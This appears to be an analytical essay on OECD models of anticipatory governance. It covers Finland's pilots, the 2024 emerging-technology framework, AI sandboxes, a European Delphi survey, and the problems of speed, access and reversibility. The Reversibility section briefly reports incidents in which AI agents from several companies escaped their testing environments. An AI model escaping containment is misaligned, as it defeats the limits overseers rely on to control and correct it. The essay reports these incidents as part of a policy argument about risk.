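The revised model keeps the twelve mechanisms and adds two layers. Functions are the regular jobs in government that each mechanism needs, such as budgeting or oversight, and roles assign those jobs to particular bodies. For Finland, the OECD made recommendations under nine functions, including these:

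| Function | Proposed role | Example of a proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Government transition | Prime Minister's Office and Ministry of Finance | Keep a record of long-term reforms for incoming governments |
| Government planning | Prime Minister's Office, working with parliament's Committee for the Future | Run a standing committee of senior leaders with resources to commission studies and pilots |
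| Budgeting | Ministry of Finance | Allocate money more flexibly and test ways to include uncertainty in fiscal plans |
| Legislation | Ministry of Justice | Explore a "right to challenge", under which public bodies could seek exemption from a rule by showing how they would improve results |
| Human resources | Ministry of Finance | Help managers identify tasks they can give up to make time for anticipatory work |
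| Oversight | State audit office | Trace which scenarios officials used or ignored, and why |

The new layers are most useful for assigning responsibility. The original mechanism for learning loops did not require any particular body to check that results reached policy makers. An audit office could do this by asking a ministry what it had done with a scenario and publishing the answer.

Motivation remains a difficulty. The standing committee is meant to create demand for anticipation, but senior leaders have to want anticipation enough to set up the committee and keep attending. The revision helps even less with choosing where to begin, because it adds functions and roles to an already long list. Much of the work would also fall to the Ministry of Finance, which, according to the carbon pilot, lacked a mandate and enough climate expertise.

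### Evidence from Finland and later guidance

Tõnurist and Hanson wrote the original model and helped draft both the 2021 assessment and the OECD's 2022 summary. The Finnish Ministry of Finance and Prime Minister's Office coordinated the research. These ties matter less for the findings about Finland, since a partner government has little reason to exaggerate its own failings. Tõnurist and colleagues also cite a 2020 review of the national foresight system by Pouru and colleagues, which noted the same impact gap.

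The ties matter more for the claim that the model is useful, because its authors were judging their own work and did not apply a rival framework to the same material. An OECD review in 2010 had already found that Finland's ministries worked in silos and that foresight was not part of ordinary policy making. The newer assessment was far more detailed, but its central diagnosis did not depend on the twelve mechanisms.

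The OECD's summary does not measure whether Finnish decisions improved or compare Finland with a government that had not used the model. The pilots lasted about eight months, which is too short to judge policies on childhood or a target for 2035. Finland's government approved a stronger Climate Change Act in March 2022 in response to recommendations from other advisers, so the Act is not evidence that the pilot worked.

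The 2022 reports also came too early to show whether Finland carried out the recommendations. The OECD admitted that many of them "are not new" and that Finland or its outside partners had already identified them. The gaps had remained anyway, which suggests that knowing what to do was not the main obstacle.

The guidelines Tõnurist and Orlik published for public organisations in 2025 contain five dimensions, six enabling factors and questions for self-assessment. An organisation can use such questions to start a diagnosis without a large OECD project, but the Finnish workshops suggest that self-assessment has limits. Participants agreed least about the capacities of individuals and organisations, partly because many knew only one or two public bodies well. Staff who assess their own organisation have the same narrow view, and may also want a good result.

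Five years after the original paper, Tõnurist and Orlik found that systematic anticipatory governance was still not widespread. This does not prove that the model fails, because governments that have not adopted it have not tested it. The OECD also assessed foresight capacity in several national administrations in 2025. Capacity is worth measuring, but Finland had plenty of it in 2020 and its ministries still made little use of the results of foresight work.

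## How the idea applies to emerging technology and AI

None of the Finnish pilots tested the model on a new technology, although technology was one of the reasons for developing it. The OECD's overview of the 2020 paper lists the deployment of artificial intelligence (AI), climate change and ageing as sources of unpredictable consequences. One example of anticipatory innovation in the OECD's 2021 brief for policymakers is a sandbox for exploring how AI would affect health services.

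### Early trials of a new technology

A trial may help officials with the Collingridge dilemma by letting them learn something about a technology before many people depend on it. Suppose three hospitals let an AI system decide which patients a doctor should see first. Officials can find out which patients the system misjudges and whether nurses overrule it. If the results are bad, only those three hospitals have to return to their old routines.

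The OECD had already considered this use of trials. Winickoff (2018) discussed test beds as one response to the dilemma, along with designing values into technologies and involving the public in setting research agendas. Tõnurist and Hanson paid more attention to the government that runs the trial.

In Tõnurist and Hanson's 2020 note, the OECD advises governments always to consider the opportunity costs and side effects of doing nothing, and to keep checking whether they are moving towards the future they prefer. The note contains no rule for when to permit, restrict or stop a technology. If a hospital's AI system missed one serious case in 500, officials could not tell from this advice whether to keep using it. They would need a limit on acceptable errors and a body with the power to halt the system. They would also have to decide whether the maker must prove the system safe before selling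 it or the regulator must prove it dangerous before banning it.

Anticipatory innovation governance also covers ageing and the future of the civil service, so it could hardly include such limits for every case. A government that applies it to a powerful technology has to take those limits from another source.

### The OECD's 2024 framework

The OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation has its own approach to anticipation, separate from OPSI's. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) covers fields such as synthetic biology, quantum technology, neurotechnology and AI. It has five elements, which overlap with some of the twelve mechanisms:

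| Element | What governments should do | Closest mechanisms in the 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Agree on values and build them in, from the research agenda to deployment | Public interest and participation |
| Strategic intelligence | Scan for new technologies, then assess their risks and possible futures | Data and measurement; sense-making |
| Stakeholder engagement | Involve the public and other interested groups early, without letting the loudest dominate | Public interest and participation; vested interests and cognitive biases |
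| Agile regulation | Test and revise rules, and use standards and codes of conduct alongside law | Alternatives exploration and experimentation; learning loops |
| International co-operation | Develop shared evidence and norms across borders | Networks and partnerships, in part |

Tõnurist and Hanson ask how a government must change to explore and experiment in any policy field, whereas the framework covers how governments, researchers and companies can shape a technology while they are still developing it. Trials are central to the 2020 concept, but in the framework they are one tool of agile regulation.

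The framework is also more definite about values than the 2020 definition, which leaves open who decides which future "we" want. It starts from the values that liberal democracies share. It also treats international agreement as a task in itself, which is useful for technologies that companies develop in one country and sell in many. However, the OECD's highlights of the framework do not discuss the budget procedures and changes of government that caused so much trouble in Finland.

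The framework comes somewhat closer to a rule for intervention. It asks governments to assess each technology on six dimensions to judge how concerned they should be and whether it is ripe for intervention. The assessment may help them decide when to act, but the highlights do not specify which findings would justify a ban. The appropriate response will vary with the technology. The OECD notes that the risks and benefits of quantum computing are still speculative, while AI already has governance principles and emerging regulation. For AI, the remaining work may therefore be to fill gaps and coordinate.

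Only limited evidence suggests that one approach grew out of the other. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023), a chapter that proposed an early version of the framework, cites OPSI's report on Finland to show that governments were also trying to become less reactive outside science policy. It does not cite Tõnurist and Hanson's 2020 paper. It cites Guston for the groundwork in technology policy, and Tõnurist and Hanson had also drawn on Guston, so some of the resemblance probably comes from a common source.

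The framework has become the more visible of the two approaches in technology policy. Science ministers welcomed it in 2024, and its five elements form the basis of a toolkit for neurotechnology, according to the OECD web page *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*. The OECD also used it to review national policies on synthetic biology, as Bergeson and Hutton report in *OECD Publishes Policy Paper on Anticipatory Governance for Responsible Innovation* (2026). Governments can draw on both approaches. Business Finland's policy brief on governing new technologies, *Uusien teknologioiden ennakoiva hallinta* (2026), cites both Tõnurist and Orlik's guidelines and a primer from the technology strand.

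### The five elements applied to AI

In *Steering AI's Future*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) sorted existing work on AI governance, most of it the OECD's own, under the five elements of the 2024 framework. They cite that framework but not Tõnurist and Hanson. One person, Jamie Berryhill, contributed to both strands, giving expert input to OPSI's work in 2020 and helping with the 2025 paper's section on strategic intelligence.

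For guiding values, Perset and colleagues point to the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. An online catalogue lists tools for putting the principles into practice, such as ways to reduce bias or explain a system's output. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that developers have trouble finding such tools and even more trouble knowing which work best.

The main example of strategic intelligence is the AI Incidents Monitor, launched in November 2023. It uses machine learning to find and classify news reports of events in which AI caused harm or could have. Officials can use it to follow known problems and look for early signs of new ones. But at the time of the paper it relied only on the media, so its data were probably incomplete and perhaps unrepresentative. For example, journalists will report on a chatbot that insults a celebrity sooner than on a benefits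 system that wrongly rejects a few hundred claims. The OECD planned to accept reports from the public and to add court rulings and decisions by oversight bodies.

An OECD expert group on AI futures looked further ahead, using a literature review, expert discussions and public comments to identify 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy responses. It then chose priorities among them. One of the ten priority risks was that institutions would fail to keep up with AI. The priority responses included clearer liability for harm and possible "red lines" around certain uses. The red lines are the closest thing in the paper to a rule for stopping a technology. The group recommended considering them but, in the list Perset and colleagues give, did not say where they should lie.

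For agile regulation, Perset and colleagues discuss three approaches: sandboxes, standards and "by-design" methods that build principles such as privacy into a system from the start, and guidelines for responsible business conduct. Sandboxes are the closest of these to the trials that Tõnurist and Hanson want. They typically last about six months, and the possible gains and difficulties depend on who is involved:

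| | Possible benefits | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Evidence for long-term policy; a chance to correct rules that block innovation or leave people unsafe | Too little technical expertise; products that cross several fields; deciding which firms are eligible |
| Firms | Clearer rules, faster approval and easier access to capital | Few places and selection criteria that are hard to understand |
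| Consumers | New and possibly safer products | Harm if the regulator runs the sandbox or its safeguards badly |

Norway's data protection authority opened a sandbox in 2020 for AI projects that use personal data. Spain set one up to clarify the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, and to help companies prepare for it. Both are mainly meant to help firms follow rules that legislators have already chosen. In Tõnurist and Hanson's loop, officials would also use the results to reconsider the goal. Singapore's 2023 sandbox for generative AI is closer to this because its organisers wanted it to inform future standards. Perset and colleagues explain what each sandbox was for, but do not report whether any changed a rule.

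### What European experts expected to work

A survey of European specialists gives some reason to doubt how much sandboxes can achieve. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi in mid-2024. In a Delphi study, experts answer several rounds of questions without knowing who else is taking part. The usual aim is consensus, but a Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements about what governments should do. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

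In the second round, 18 experts rated six ways to keep the AI Act effective as technology changes. With a maximum possible score of 90, the totals were:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 80 |
| Updates through secondary legislation | 71 |
| A definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies | 65 |
| Rules based on the level of risk | 65 |
| Standards developed with industry | 64 |
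| National sandboxes and test beds | 61 |

Sandboxes came last, although half the experts still rated them somewhat or very important. Some doubted their value because modern AI needs so much data and computing power that a few large companies dominate it. Sandboxes can help small firms understand the law, but they don't provide the computing power those firms lack.

The top result is also a problem for the 2020 model, because none of its twelve mechanisms is enforcement. A ministry could run excellent trials and write a good rule, but still lack the staff to enforce it.

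Most of the panel (80%) also disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, assessments and codes of practice. The 2024 framework recommends such measures only as a complement to public rules, so it differs from the panel's view in emphasis. While 86% of the panel wanted strong global instruments for governing AI by 2030, only 28% thought them likely.

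These are the opinions of a small group. Only two industry respondents took part in the first round and one in the second, which may explain some of the support for formal regulation. The experts also answered while the EU was still working out how to implement the AI Act, so they were judging its sandboxes on expectations rather than results. But Ojanen and colleagues argue that companies also want legal certainty, so the finding about enforcement depends less on who was on the panel.

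### Speed

In the first round, 81% of the experts thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. To illustrate how far behind governments could fall, suppose the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, double in length every 3.6 months.

The OECD planned for the Finnish project to run for 22 months, from August 2020 to June 2022. At the assumed rate, the length of task that the best AI model can complete would double about 6.1 times in 22 months, which is roughly 70-fold growth. If the best model could complete a one-hour task when such a project began, its successors could complete a 70-hour task by the end. AI's effects on society would not necessarily grow 70-fold, since they also depend on how people use it. But officials who designed a policy around the first model would be applying it to a very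 different technology.

The best reply is that the Finnish project tried to reform a government, and a single trial can be much faster if the government already has the staff, money and legal powers. A sandbox usually lasts six months, which at the same assumed rate means fewer than two doublings, or about threefold growth. Some of what officials learn will also stay useful after the model they tested is replaced. They might learn from the hospital trial that nobody is responsible for checking the system's advice, which would need fixing whichever model the hospitals used. The error rates measured in the trial would go out of date much sooner.

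This reply applies only to governments that have already built the capacity. Finland had decades of experience with foresight and still needed the project. Speed is therefore a reason to keep a permanent trial team, with authority to repeat its tests when a new model appears, rather than set up a new team for each technology.

### Access

A government also needs access to the technology. Companies develop and test AI models before releasing them, so their strongest models may not be public. A ministry that runs trials with public models would then be studying less advanced technology than the companies already have. Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to steer early in its development, and that period may be over, or nearly over, before officials see the product.

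A voluntary sandbox does not solve this, because companies choose what to enter. One Delphi expert complained that developers in the UK had promised early access for testing but had not provided it. The incident monitor is not much help either if it depends on journalists finding out what happened inside a company.

Tõnurist and Hanson's mechanism for networks and partnerships is a partial solution. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* notes that officials can learn more from companies when industry leads regulation or shares responsibility for it, but that these arrangements have sometimes left the public poorly protected. Investors can also apply pressure. Perset and colleagues cite Norway's 1.4-trillion-dollar wealth fund, which announced in 2023 that it would ask its portfolio companies to show that they managed AI risks responsibly.

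A legal right to test unreleased models would be a stronger reply. It is compatible with the 2020 concept, but legislators would have to create it, because goodwill and partnership do not. Regulators would also need people who can examine the models, and Perset and colleagues list a lack of technical expertise among the main difficulties with AI sandboxes.

### Reversibility

Small trials cannot reproduce some of the harms that most worry AI experts. In the Delphi panel, 55% named the concentration of power in AI companies among the most prominent risks of AI for democratic societies, and 46% named disinformation and related manipulation of voters. A trial of an AI product in three hospitals, for example, would not let officials observe how its maker dominates a national market.

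A trial may itself be dangerous when the harm it could cause cannot be undone. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on 4 December 2026, begins with recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement rather than a sealed computer system, but it also depends on limiting any damage.

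In the article, which gives their own views and not the OECD's, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé point out that officials usually assess a risk by estimating how likely and how severe it is. Many AI risks have little history to go on, and a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict what it will do in use. Waiting for better evidence has a drawback, since companies are already adopting the technology. According to the OECD, 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025.

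A guide by three researchers, supported by the Montreal AI institute Mila, offers an alternative. Governments could make society more resilient by reducing its weak points, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping their ability to adapt. For instance, they don't need to know how likely a cyberattack is to see that hospitals should be able to keep working during one.

This is also the best answer to objections to experiments, because a government can test its defences without creating the danger. A health ministry could ask one hospital to work for a day with its non-essential systems switched off, record which patients had to wait, and then turn the systems back on. It could not responsibly launch an AI-assisted cyberattack to learn the same thing. The exercise would be small and reversible, even though a real attack might be neither. It would follow Tõnurist and Hanson's emphasis on learning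 in real settings and Fuerth's preference for rehearsal when mistakes could be permanent.

Resilience helps only against damage that a society can absorb and repair. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the government has to prevent it. To do that, it needs a rule for restricting or stopping a technology, and the 2020 note doesn't provide one.

### Forecasting AI

Tõnurist and Hanson based their case for experiments partly on Pierre Wack's claim that forecasts fail at major shifts. In the highlights of its 2024 framework, the OECD observed that the release of generative AI "took many by surprise". This fits Wack's claim but is weak evidence for it, because the OECD did not compare any forecasts with what happened.

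At least one of the Delphi panel's forecasts has held up so far. In mid-2024 the panel thought it rather unlikely that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models on safety grounds in the next few years, and Ojanen and colleagues later noted the lack of such restrictions. But the panel was predicting that policy would stay much as it was, and Wack accepted that such forecasts are often right.

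A better test would score many dated forecasts of AI progress and look at how the bad ones went wrong. Suppose AI kept improving at a rapid but steady rate. Forecasters who expected next year's models to be much like this year's would be far off, while those who extrapolated the current rate might come close. That result would be evidence against expecting too little change, but not against forecasting itself.

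A ministry cannot know in advance which forecasters will be right. Company leaders have a commercial incentive to predict rapid progress, so officials have reason to discount their forecasts, even though they may be correct. Preparing for several speeds of progress is safer than choosing one forecast, if at least one scenario is faster than the ministry's own experts think likely. The Finnish officials who preferred highly probable futures would have been inclined to leave that scenario out.
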